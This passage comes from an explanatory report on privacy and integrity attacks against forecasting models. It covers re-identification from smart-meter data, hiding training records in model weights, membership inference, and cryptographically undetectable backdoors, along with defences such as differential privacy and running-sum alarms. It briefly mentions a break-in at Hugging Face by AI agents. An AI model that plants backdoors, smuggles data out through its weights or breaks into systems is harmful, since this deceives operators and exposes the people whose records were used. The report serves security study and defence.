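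Hourly readings revealed almost as much, with a score of 0.54 for homes with more than two residents. Scores fell mostly between two-hour and daily readings, then levelled off at roughly 0.36 for large homes, flats and heat pumps. Switching from 15-minute to hourly readings therefore does little to protect customers' privacy. Daily readings protect it more, but a utility can't use them to train an hourly forecaster.

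Deleting customers' names does not make the readings anonymous. Voyez, Allard and colleagues (2022), in *Unique in the Smart Grid*, studied 2.5 million half-hourly household records and found that five consecutive readings were enough to pick out more than 90% of the households. Anyone who learned five of a neighbour's readings could probably find the rest of that neighbour's readings for the year in the data. Rounding every reading to the nearest kilowatt made the data much less useful, and an attacker could still re-identify some households.

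Medical signals can identify people too. *Privacy Risks in Time Series Forecasting* (Johansson, Olsson and colleagues, 2025) describes electroencephalogram (EEG) recordings, which measure the brain's electrical activity, as highly distinctive to each person. A glucose history with meals and insulin doses shows when a person eats and how well they control their diabetes.

### Hiding records in a model

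An intruder who reaches the archive can copy these records directly, and the malicious packages of 2026 sent stolen passwords out over the network. A careful operator might therefore train on a machine with no outside connection. Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) showed in *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* that malicious training code could still get records out by hiding them in the model. If the operator later publishes the model, hands it to a contractor or lets customers query it, the attacker can then recover the records.

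The simplest method works because a model rarely needs its weights to full precision. The code trains the model normally, compresses and encrypts some of the training records, and writes the result over the last bits of every weight. An attacker with a copy of the weights reads those bits back.

The code can also hide records during training by adding a term to the loss, much as a blind backdoor does. One such term correlates the weights with the secret values. Another pushes each weight to be positive where the secret bit is 1 and negative where it is 0.

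If the attacker can only query the model, malicious training code can leak data through a method called capacity abuse. The code generates extra training inputs, such as images that are black except for one pixel, and gives each a label that encodes part of a real record. The model memorises these pairs. The attacker knows how the code generates the inputs, so they can submit the same inputs to the trained model and rebuild the record from the labels it returns.

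The table shows results for a network that classified faces as male or female. With normal training, its accuracy was 97.44%. The last column gives average errors on a scale from 0 to 255, the range of a pixel's brightness.

| Method | Attacker needs | Accuracy | Training data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20 bits of each weight | Weights | 97.33% | 1.15 MB of compressed data, no errors |
| Weights that follow the secret values | Weights | 97.27% | About 200 images, error 15.0 |
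| Signs of the weights | Weights | 97.45% | About 25 images, error 0.15 |
| Capacity abuse | Queries | 96.94% | 17 images, error 11.4 |

An operator would be unlikely to notice a drop of half a percentage point. On a harder task, recognising 530 individuals, capacity abuse cut a similar network's accuracy by 2.6 to 3.7 points. The largest leak came from a text classifier with 2.6 million weights. The low bits of those weights held about 7 MB of compressed text, equivalent to 70% of the training documents, and the classifier was as accurate as a normal model.

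All of these models were classifiers. The low-bit method should work on a forecaster without change. Capacity abuse might leak more data per query, since a forecaster returns a number instead of a label. The code could train a demand model to output 1,007 MW for one meaningless input and 1,012 MW for the next, to encode readings of 7 and 12. The gain may be small, though, because Song and colleagues found that training failed when they tried storing more than four bits in each input.

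### How much a forecaster could hold

A model with one million weights and 16 spare bits in each has room for 16 million bits, or 2 MB, of other data. A half-hourly meter produces 48 × 365 = 17,520 readings a year. Two bytes can store any whole number up to 65,535, which is enough for a home's half-hourly use in watt-hours, so a year of readings takes 35,040 bytes. The model could hold a year of readings from about 57 homes, or more with compression.

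Overwriting the last 16 bits of a 32-bit weight changes it by less than 0.8%. In the example utility's formula, this could raise the base from 1,000 to at most 1,004 MW, the slope from 20 to at most 20.125, and the threshold from 18 to at most 18.125 °C. The forecast at 30 °C would stay between 1,237 and 1,246 MW, well within the model's usual error. However, the formula's three weights can store only three readings, one in each.

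Larger forecasters can hold far more hidden data. The LSTM network that Johansson and colleagues used for electricity data has about 52,000 weights, enough to hide three household-years of readings. A file as large as ECMWF's 2.55 GB checkpoint could hold about 36,000 household-years if it consisted entirely of 32-bit weights. ECMWF has no household data to hide, so a more realistic hiding place would be a large pretrained forecaster that a utility fine-tunes on its customers' readings.

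An operator can erase anything in the low bits by overwriting them with random noise, which should affect accuracy no more than the attack did. The operator has to do this before signing the file or recording its hash. The noise would not reliably remove data hidden by the other methods.

Those methods are harder to detect. Song and colleagues found that both loss-based methods changed the overall distribution of the weights, but to notice this, an operator would need to know that model's usual distribution. Capacity abuse caused no visible change. Reading the code may not expose the methods either, because the malicious loss terms look like regularisation, a standard way to stop a model from becoming too complex, and the invented inputs look like data augmentation, the common practice of adding altered examples to the training data.

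### Membership inference

A model can leak private data even when the software contains no malicious code. Training reduces the error on the training records, so a model often predicts those records slightly better than new ones. In membership inference, an attacker uses this difference to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. The attacker must already have the record, including the readings that the model would try to predict, and must be able to query the model.

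A small error is weak evidence by itself, because some homes are easy to predict. The attacker therefore trains shadow models, which are imitations of the target model, with the record in the training data of some and not others. The attacker then calculates

score = likelihood of the observed error if the record was in training / likelihood of that error if it was not

Suppose the shadow models trained on one home's record miss its next readings by 80 Wh on average, and the others miss by 120 Wh. Both groups of errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 Wh. The target model misses by 90 Wh. The score is e^(−0.125) / e^(−1.125), or about 2.7. An attacker who had put the chance that the record was in the training data at 50% would now put it at 73%.

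One person or home usually supplies many records, and the attacker can multiply their scores. A score of 1.1 is almost no evidence by itself, but 100 independent records with that score would combine to nearly 14,000. Real records overlap, so the evidence builds up more slowly.

### Tests on brain signals and electricity use

Johansson and colleagues tested this on an LSTM and on N-HiTS, a newer and more accurate network. Each model read 100 time steps and forecast the next 20. In each run, they trained the model on data from 20 people or electricity customers and used 20 others as non-members. They stopped training early to keep the models from fitting the training data too closely, and early stopping makes the attack harder.

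The table shows the share of true members that the best attack in each case identified. The researchers allowed false alarms on 0.1% of non-members for single records and on none for people and customers.

| Data and model | Single records | People or customers | People or customers, shadow models trained on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, N-HiTS | 23.3% | 100% | 42% |
| EEG, LSTM | 3.8% | 41% | 19% |
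| Electricity, N-HiTS | 6.7% | 73% | 13% |
| Electricity, LSTM | 4.8% | 38% | 9% |

In the first two columns of results, the attacker trained each shadow model on a random half of the 40 people or customers whose membership was in question. An outsider is more likely to train shadow models on 40 others, as in the last column. That attacker still had every record of the person they were testing, but in a further test on the EEG data, using the stronger kind of attack, a small fraction of the records was often enough.

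A developer who tests only individual records could badly underestimate the risk. One attack on the N-HiTS model identified 7.4% of individual EEG records but all 20 people the records came from.

Each run included only 20 non-members, so the absence of false alarms is weak evidence that the attack rarely makes them. An attack that wrongly flagged 5% of non-members would flag none out of 20 about 36% of the time. In a city of 100,000 homes, the same attack would wrongly flag thousands.

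The electricity results may not apply to ordinary homes. The paper calls the customers households, but the researchers excluded any whose hourly use averaged less than 200 in the dataset's units. Even on the most cautious reading of those units, that cutoff is 50 kWh an hour, about 80 times the average for the Austrian homes. The remaining customers were probably businesses or other large users. A single home's demand is more erratic, and it's unclear whether that would make the home easier or harder to identify.

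When the researchers tested forecast horizons from 5 to 80 hours on the electricity data, single records generally became easier to identify as the horizon grew. For whole customers, one attack kept improving, while two others peaked at about 20 hours. Leakage fell when the researchers increased the number of customers in training from 10 to 40. A utility would train on thousands, which should reduce the risk further, but the researchers did not test that many.

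The harm from a successful attack depends on what membership in the training data reveals. If a utility trains on every customer's meter, the attacker learns only that a home is a customer, but membership in a hospital's training data on epilepsy patients reveals a diagnosis.

### An earlier study of medical forecasters

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Time-Series Models*, Koren, Goldsteen and colleagues (2024) tested six forecasting models on EEG recordings from 32 patients and heart recordings from 600 people. They attacked only single records. Their attacker already had some of the training data, so the results are more useful for checking a model before release than for measuring what an outsider could do.

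Besides measuring squared error, the attack compares the forecast with the true outcome by general trend and by repeating pattern. On heart recordings with PatchTST, a network with 3 million weights, comparing repeating patterns identified 99% of training records at a 1% false-alarm rate. Squared error alone identified 34%. With DLinear, which has 800 weights, no version of the attack identified more than 3%.

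Larger models did not always leak more. On the EEG data, a network with only 1,000 weights was much easier to attack than PatchTST.

The two studies got very different results with this attack. Koren and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.83 for an LSTM on EEG data, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. When Johansson and colleagues ran the same type of attack on their own LSTM and EEG data, the best version scored only 0.53. Johansson and colleagues point out that Koren and colleagues' 2024 paper does not report how closely its models fitted their training data. If those models had overfitted, the attack would have looked stronger than it would against a well-trained model. Neither study tested a glucose forecaster.

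### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect a model. The usual method changes one step of training. For each example, the program calculates the gradient and shortens it if it exceeds a set length. It then adds up the gradients for the batch and adds random noise before adjusting the weights. Formally, for any two sets of training data D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible models,

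P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers. With ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.1. Apart from rare exceptions, which δ covers, an attacker could not get a score of 2.7 from one record, because no result would be more than 1.1 times as likely with the record as without it.

Johansson and colleagues trained N-HiTS this way on the electricity data and repeated their attack on single records. The last column gives errors on rescaled data.

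| Training | Members identified with 0.1% false alarms | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 0.089 |
| Shortened gradients, no noise | 5.7% | 0.092 |
| Noise level 0.2 | 5.7% | 0.094 |
| Noise level 0.8 | 4.9% | 0.098 |
| Noise level 1.0 | 3.3% | 0.105 |

The highest noise level more than halved the attack's success and raised the forecast error by 19%. With that increase, an average error of 30 MW would become about 36 MW, which could matter to a grid operator with only 50 MW in reserve. The experiment measured the noise's effect on one attack. The strength of the formal privacy guarantee is unknown because the paper does not report ε for any of these models.

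The experiment also did not test whether the noise would hide all of a customer's records together. The guarantee weakens as a customer supplies more records, because the records' values of ε add up. Each customer in this study supplied 14,881 overlapping records. Even at an ε of 0.01 per record, the customer's total would be about 149, and e^149 is so large that the guarantee would be meaningless. Developers can instead limit each customer's total effect on the model, but this requires more noise or many more customers.

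Meters can also add noise before the readings leave the home. *Efficient Data Aggregation in Smart Grids* describes meters that randomly alter their readings, so the utility never receives the true ones. The Austrian homes used about 0.3 kWh per half-hour on average. If each meter added independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 kWh, the utility would learn very little from a single reading. The noise in the total for 10,000 homes would be about 30 kWh out of 3,000, or 1%, because the errors mostly cancel. For a street of 25 homes, it would be 20%.

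This approach therefore suits a regional forecast much better than a local one. *Control and Optimisation of Power Grids Using Smart Meter Data* warns that distorted readings prevent network operators from monitoring the grid precisely. A household can also hide its habits by charging and discharging a battery, which leaves the meter accurate but makes demand harder to forecast.

### Federated training

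In federated training, each utility, hospital or device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting model changes to a central server, which averages them into the next version. The server does not store the original records, such as meter readings, so a thief who breaks into it will not find them there.

The changes themselves can reveal records. Suppose the example utility trains its formula jointly with its neighbours, using squared error, and sends the gradient from a single record. The temperature was 30 °C, the forecast was 1,240 MW and actual demand was 1,250 MW. The gradient for the base is 2 × (1,240 − 1,250) = −20, and the gradient for the slope is −20 times the 12 degrees above 18, or −240. The server divides −240 by −20 and gets 12, so the temperature was 30 °C. It can then calculate the forecast and add half of 20 to recover the actual demand of 1,250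 MW.

An update from a large batch mixes many records, which makes it much harder to reverse. Participants can also use cryptography that gives the server only the sum of everyone's updates. Neither measure protects the finished model, which was trained on all the records and may still be vulnerable to membership inference. Adding differential privacy would reduce that risk but make the model less accurate.

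Federated training does not stop malicious training code either. Song and colleagues note that earlier systems for private joint training assume all participants have agreed on a public training algorithm, and that the attacks in their own paper would work if someone tricked the participants into using a malicious one. A compromised package could deliver such an algorithm to every participant who installed it.

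### Limiting access to weights and forecasts

Keeping the weights private stops an outsider from reading records out of the weights' bits or signs, but not from using capacity abuse or membership inference, which need only queries. As with false-input attacks, a company that sells forecasts for any data its customers submit is therefore much more exposed than a grid operator that accepts no outside queries.

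A limit on queries would slow capacity abuse. Recovering the 17 faces took 170,000 inputs, so an attacker limited to 1,000 queries a day would need nearly six months. The service could also refuse inputs that no real meter would produce, although a careful attacker might design more realistic ones. Neither measure would do much to prevent membership inference, which needs far fewer queries and uses genuine records. The service could also forecast only as far ahead as customers need, since longer forecasts leaked more in the electricity tests.

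A demand forecast for a single home is itself private data. If it shows almost no demand for the next two weeks, the residents are probably going on holiday. Anyone with access to the forecast can learn that without attacking the model, so the operator should restrict such forecasts as tightly as the meter readings.

When an operator needs only a regional forecast, it can train the forecaster on totals and keep household readings out of it. But Koren and colleagues cite research in which attackers worked out whose data had gone into a published total. Suppose an attacker already has the readings of 1,000 homes and wants to know which homes a total includes. Each half-hourly total gives one equation, so a year provides 17,520 equations for 1,000 unknowns. The operator can make this harder by publishing shorter series and including more homes in each total.

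## How these threats differ from ordinary software security risks

Many attacks on forecasting software would begin with a stolen password or an unsafe file format, as attacks on other software do. The arguments for treating them as a separate kind of threat concern data, model weights, errors and repairs, and some of these arguments are stronger than others.

### Data, weights and code

Changing how most software behaves requires editing its code. A forecaster's behaviour also depends on its training records, so anyone who can write to the example utility's demand archive can lower the slope from 20 to 19, even if the utility reviews every line of code.

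Attackers can steer ordinary programs with data too. In the elementary-data compromise, an automated job ran the text of a comment as a command. Developers can fix a job like that by making it treat comments only as text. Training has no equivalent fix, because a forecaster that ignored its records would learn nothing. So the utility has to guard its archive as carefully as its code.

Nobody can review a large model's weights line by line. Most people can't read a compiled program either, but if the developers publish the source code, a reviewer can rebuild the program and check that the two versions match. Retraining a neural network on the same data often gives slightly different weights, so a mismatch is weak evidence of tampering. Smaller models are easier to review, and an engineer can check a formula with three weights against common sense in a minute.

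### Errors that look like ordinary misses

An ordinary software flaw often causes a crash or an answer that a tester can prove wrong. Forecasts are nearly always wrong by some amount, so a corrupted forecast can pass for an ordinary error. Suppose poisoning makes the example utility's forecasts 12 MW too low on 30 °C days, and its ordinary errors on those days average zero with a standard deviation of 40 MW. The average of n independent errors has a standard error of 40/√n, so the 12 MW bias reaches two standard errors only when n is at least (80/12)², or about 45 days. A utility with 20 such days a year would need more than two summers of records to reach that threshold.

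Conventional software can also give plausible wrong answers. A payroll program might underpay everyone by 1%, but an accountant can work out the right pay the same day. Nobody can check a forecast of tomorrow's demand against actual demand until tomorrow, and for the longest forecasts that Xiang and colleagues attacked, the last true value arrives after 30 days.

When people act on a forecast, the outcome may no longer show whether the forecast was accurate. If an app predicts a glucose level of 185 mg/dL and the patient takes insulin, a later reading of 90 does not show that the forecast was wrong. Grid operators have the same problem when they respond to a high demand forecast by asking large customers to use less electricity.

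### Patches and signatures

Salesforce's fix for Uni2TS stopped settings files from running an attacker's code. A patch of that kind can't repair a forecaster trained on false records, because the false relationship stays in the weights until the operator retrains on clean data. Continuing to train the same model may not be enough. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) show how to convert any neural network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same outputs but whose gradients are all zero, so gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes it.

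Like corrupted training data, credentials stolen in a conventional break-in can remain a threat after the software is patched. But an operator can cancel a password in minutes, whereas rebuilding a data archive and retraining the model takes much longer.

A valid signature shows only that a file is unchanged, so an unsound file can still carry one. This is true of both models and ordinary packages such as elementary-data. Reviewers can at least examine a signed program they distrust, but Goldwasser and colleagues' main result is that for some models, examining the weights would not reveal a problem.

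### The 2022 result on undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a customer who pays an outside company to train a classifier. The company returns a backdoored model h̃ instead of the honest model h, and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can flip the model's answer for any input by changing that input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A,

|P(A(h) = 1) − P(A(h̃) = 1)| is negligible

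A(h) = 1 means the test reports a backdoor. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, and "negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or 1 over any other fixed power of n.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe one backdoor that works with any model. It relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a signature checker to the network and treats the least significant digits of each input as a possible signature of the rest. Ordinary inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the model behaves normally until the attacker adds one to an input, and the checker then sets the output. A customer who only submits inputs and reads outputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor, but one who inspects the network could find the checker because it isn't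 disguised.

Many demand-forecasting models have too few inputs for an attacker to fit a digital signature into their spare digits. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, and a decimal digit holds about 3.3, so the attacker would need about 155 readings with a digit to spare. A model that takes 24 temperature readings has far too few, but a global weather model has plenty.

The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from customers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to a method called random Fourier features, in which the first layer of weights is random and stays fixed, and training sets only the second layer. The model computes

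h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers, gᵢ · x is a weighted sum of the inputs, and the wᵢ are the trained weights. The attacker draws the gᵢ from a special distribution, so that adding the secret key to x shifts every cosine by about half a turn. This reverses its sign. The cosine of 36° is 0.81, for example, and the cosine of 216° is −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

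A forecaster built this way might output 1,100 MW plus the sum. If the sum were 140 MW, the key would reverse its sign and change the forecast from 1,240 MW to 960 MW. Goldwasser and colleagues proved their result for classifiers, but the argument should carry over to forecasters, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers and otherwise trains the model honestly.

The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm, even on a quantum computer, can solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Anyone who could tell the special distribution from a truly random one could also solve those lattice problems. The paper gives a similar construction for neural networks with one hidden layer of random units, each with a bend like the one in the example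 formula. That construction instead assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of fully connected points in a large random network of points.

None of this shows that a deployed forecaster contains such a backdoor, or that an attacker could easily plant one. Developers normally train every layer of a neural network. Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction, which requires control of the training process, a proof of concept and leave open whether it would survive further training. They think poisoned data would probably leave traces that statistical tests could find.

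The attacker must also alter the live inputs. Anyone who obtains an altered input and its original can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. A customer could block the attack by supplying the random numbers for training and demanding proof that the company used them, but producing that proof takes much more computation than the training itself.

### Replies since 2022

A backdoor's secret key is useful only if it lets the attacker do something that others can't. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the lattice-based backdoor's key gives no such advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

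One backdoor construction gives the key holder a very large advantage, and even unlimited computing power would rarely reveal it. It applies to certain deep networks whose first layer is fixed, random and compresses n inputs into m numbers. The best possible test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one with an advantage of about √(m/n), ignoring smaller factors, so reducing that advantage to 0.1 takes roughly 100-fold compression. The key changes the input a lot while barely changing the output, whereas most attackers on a forecaster would want a small change in the input to change the output a lot.

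Two papers from May 2026 extend the idea to widely used types of image classifier. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove that no efficient test can distinguish their backdoored models from the original model with random noise added to its weights. The proof relies on an assumption like the one for the 2022 one-layer networks. In *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training would not produce the noisy model. Their own attack avoids the noise, but they only conjecture that it is undetectable.

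*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) presents a result that favours defenders against data poisoning. It applies to attackers who can reveal a backdoor's trigger rule to a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training can teach the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard for that defender to learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models and found no configuration in which a backdoor both worked and resisted reconstruction.

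The defender still needs examples known to contain the trigger, and obtaining them may be the hardest part. The proof also excludes attackers who optimise the poisoned inputs themselves, so it may not cover a method like BackTime.

An operator may be able to remove a backdoor's effect without finding the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) suggest averaging the model's output over slightly noisy copies of each input. This cancels small manipulations, but an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger ones. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that instead calculates each answer from the model's outputs at other, randomly chosen inputs. This works when the true relationship is close to a straight line or a polynomial.

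The example utility's demand follows a straight line above 18 °C, so the forecast at 30 °C should equal twice the forecast at 28 °C minus the forecast at 26 °C, or 2 × 1,200 − 1,160 = 1,240 MW. A backdoor that acts only at 30 °C cannot affect this result. But using points on opposite sides of the bend at 18 °C gives the wrong answer. For example, 23 and 16 °C give 2 × 1,100 − 1,000 = 1,200 MW. Real demand has many such bends, so the method would need a good deal of adaptation.

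*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) shows that, under its assumptions, defence against backdoors is impossible for types of model rich enough to support obfuscation. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses it to build undetectable backdoors, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider the technique far from practical.

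### What attackers do in practice

These results describe what a skilled and patient attacker could do. Most attackers use the easiest method that works, which is often a stolen password, an unpatched server or an unsafe default setting. If that is also true of attacks on forecasting software, ordinary security measures would prevent most of them, and operators might do more good by spending money on patching and login protection than on detecting backdoors.

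*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known version of this argument. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no real incident in which attackers had used gradients. They also examined data from a security company's deep-learning detector for phishing websites, which was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers studied a small sample of the rest and found that the tricks used were decades old.

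In a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the teams in first and third place relied only on their knowledge of the field. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Researchers usually measure how much effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the human work.

Other reviews reach similar conclusions. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and noted that academics had carried out some of the "real-world" attacks without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on software that detects network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues on the lack of evidence that attackers use gradients.

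Newer breach figures also support ordinary security measures, although stolen passwords are no longer the most common way in. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) describes Verizon's latest annual report, which covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that attackers got in through software vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches and through stolen credentials in 13%. Passwork, which sells password software and so has an interest in the subject, points out that the 13% counts only the first step of a breach, and that credential abuse occurred at some stage in 39%.

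Attackers can get into forecasting software much as they get into other software. An intruder with write access to a forecasting model can change a slope from 20 to 10 without using gradients, and keeping intruders out prevents this. But an operator's own security does little when someone compromises its weather vendor, because the false readings come from an authorised sender through the proper channel.

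Incident databases are also a poor guide to attacks that look like ordinary forecast errors. Victims of successful phishing usually notice missing money, but a utility that runs short on a hot afternoon may blame the weather. Apruzzese and colleagues say of their title's claim, "We cannot prove it (yet)". Their point about human effort may also apply less as attackers automate more of the work, as in the break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents.

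### An alleged case in finance

There is little public evidence that anyone has deliberately corrupted operational forecasting software. The attack experiments on demand, weather and glucose forecasts used simulations or recorded data. Investigators of the 2026 package compromises reported stolen credentials but no altered forecasts. The closest documented match is a criminal case in finance that has not gone to trial.

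In September 2025, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against Jian Wu, who built models that forecast the prices of stocks and other assets (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Prosecutors allege that he secretly changed the models' parameters after his employer had approved and released them, and tested models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. They say this earned him about $23 million in inflated pay, and that when the firm found out, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

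A parallel civil complaint from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) names the firm as Two Sigma. It alleges that Wu manipulated at least 14 models between November 2021 and August 2023, according to FX News Group's *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma*. The SEC separately alleged that Two Sigma had known since 2019 that some employees had unrestricted access to the database of model parameters, according to the law firm Carlton Fields. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to affected funds and accounts, according to ThinkAdvisor (2025). Wu blamed any losses on the firm's "abysmally weak controls" and said researchers commonly changed their own models without approval.

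The charges remain allegations, and Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced them. The alleged motive was higher pay, not sabotage, and the announcement does not say whether the models used machine learning. The alleged weakness was an ordinary one. Too many people could write to a database, and comparing the live parameters with the approved ones would have exposed the changes. Even so, the changes allegedly continued for almost two years in a business where firms can soon check forecasts against market prices.

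### Random faults and chosen ones

Companies protecting office systems often worry most about secrecy. When a forecast drives a physical process, correct numbers and a working service may matter more than secrecy. For example, New England's grid operator publishes its demand forecast, so stealing a copy would do no harm, but falsifying it could leave customers without power.

Shutting down a compromised forecasting system may also be dangerous. A company can usually disconnect a compromised office server and accept the inconvenience, but control-room staff without a forecast still have to decide which power stations to start, and a patient whose insulin pump stops still needs insulin. An attacker could exploit a cautious operator by sending readings that look tampered with, so that the operator's alarm switches off a forecaster that is working correctly.

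Safety engineers often estimate risk from the rate at which equipment fails by chance, but an attacker can choose when a failure happens. Suppose the example utility's forecast is 60 MW too low for one hour. In any of the ten tightest hours of the year, this error leaves customers 10 MW short and costs them $100,000 at the price assumed earlier. In other hours, assume the utility can buy the missing power cheaply. A fault in a random hour has a 10 in 8,760 chance of hitting a tight one, so its expected cost from unmet demand is about $114. An attacker who chooses a tight hour causes the full $100,000 loss, 876 times as much, with the same error.

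Random testing can also miss a backdoor. If a forecaster makes no large errors on 10,000 independent, randomly chosen cases, the tester can be 95% confident that its rate of large errors in similar conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. This bound is useful for faults that occur by chance, but it doesn't limit how often a backdoor can cause errors, because the attacker supplies the trigger instead of waiting for it to occur.

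Past records are less useful for predicting attacks than for predicting random equipment faults, which often occur at a fairly steady rate. An attacker may try again the day after a success, and will look for a way around any new safeguard.

The table compares typical cases of a conventional flaw, a poisoned model and a false input.

| | Conventional flaw | Poisoned model | False input |
|---|---|---|---|
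| Cause | A mistake in code or settings | False records in the training data | False readings at prediction time |
| Visible sign | Often a crash, an unexpected program or strange network traffic | Often none, or errors only in certain conditions | A feed or forecast that disagrees with independent sources |
| Test | Review the code and scan for known flaws | Compare the archive with an independent copy, or the forecasts with those of a model trained on trusted data | Compare the readings with independent sources |
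| Repair | Install a patch and cancel any exposed credentials | Restore the records and retrain | Replace the readings and rerun the forecast, then remove them from the training archive |

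## Detecting a corrupted forecaster, falling back and recovering

Even if an operator can't tell from a model's weights whether somebody has corrupted it, they can still check its forecasts against outcomes. The residual is the forecast minus the outcome. If the example utility forecasts 1,180 MW and demand reaches 1,240 MW, the residual is −60 MW. A sound forecaster misses by that much fairly often, so one such miss means little, but a run of them in the same direction is suspicious.

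### A running-sum alarm

A running-sum alarm, which statisticians call CUSUM, adds up this evidence from day to day. To catch forecasts that are too low, the utility calculates

S today = max(0, S yesterday − residual − k)

and investigates when S exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k stops small misses from piling up, and a common choice is half the bias that the operator most wants to catch. The max keeps S at zero or above, so a good month can't build up credit that would hide a bad one.

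Suppose the utility's errors on hot afternoons have a standard deviation of 40 MW, as before, and the utility sets k at 20 MW and h at 160 MW. A false weather feed starts to affect its forecasts on the third hot day.

| Hot day | Residual | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +15 MW | 0 − 15 − 20 = −35, so 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −30 MW | 0 + 30 − 20 | 10 |
| 3 | −70 MW | 10 + 70 − 20 | 60 |
| 4 | −50 MW | 60 + 50 − 20 | 90 |
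| 5 | −85 MW | 90 + 85 − 20 | 155 |
| 6 | −45 MW | 155 + 45 − 20 | 180 |

The alarm sounds on the sixth day, the fourth of the attack. A separate check of each day, with the common limit of three standard deviations (120 MW), would have missed the attack. To catch forecasts that are too high, the utility runs a second sum that adds the residual instead of subtracting it.

The outcomes have to come from a meter that the attacker can't alter, such as a separate one at the substation. Staff also need to correct for their own actions. If they asked large customers to cut 30 MW because the forecast was high, they should add those 30 MW back to measured demand before calculating the residual.

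### False alarms and delay

A lower threshold catches corruption sooner but produces more false alarms. The table gives the average wait before an alarm, counted in hot days, for one sum with k set to 20 MW. The figures come from a standard approximation that assumes independent, normally distributed errors.

| Threshold | Between false alarms | To notice forecasts 12 MW too low | To notice forecasts 60 MW too low |
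|---|---|---|---|
| 80 MW | 39 | 16 | 3 |
| 120 MW | 119 | 33 | 4 |
| 160 MW | 338 | 60 | 5 |

With 20 such days a year, the highest threshold gives a false alarm about once in 17 years but takes three summers to detect the 12 MW bias from the earlier poisoning example. The lowest threshold detects it within one summer but gives a false alarm about every two years.

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, advises operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones. This comparison is also useful for an alarm that monitors a forecaster. If somebody corrupts the forecaster once in ten years, the 80 MW threshold gives about five false alarms for each real one, and staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slow to act on the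 next alarm.

An operator can tolerate more false alarms if the first response is cheap. At the costs assumed earlier, running an unneeded plant for a day costs $8,000, while a two-hour shortfall after a forecast that is 60 MW too low costs customers $200,000. The extra plant is worth starting whenever the chance of that shortfall is above 4%. The utility could therefore use two thresholds, adding reserve and checking its weather feeds at 80 MW, then stopping use of the forecaster at 160 MW.

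The alarm is poor at catching slow drift. A bias smaller than k adds less to S each day than the allowance subtracts, so S keeps returning to zero until a chance run of large errors pushes it over the threshold. An attacker who increased the bias by 1 MW a month would stay under 20 MW for more than a year and a half. Lowering k would help, but the utility would then need a higher threshold to avoid false alarms, and large errors would take longer to reach it.

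It is also poor at detecting a backdoor that is rarely triggered. A backdoor that lowers a single afternoon's forecast by 60 MW raises S by about 40 MW, and a few ordinary days bring S back to zero. A 250 MW error would set off the alarm at once, but customers would already have lost power.

The example counts hot afternoons separately because mixing them with other days would hide the bias. A 12 MW bias on twenty days shifts the year's average residual by less than 1 MW. But splitting the days into more categories leaves fewer days in each and adds more sources of false alarms, so an operator can't keep a separate sum for every kind of weather.

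### Comparing two forecasts

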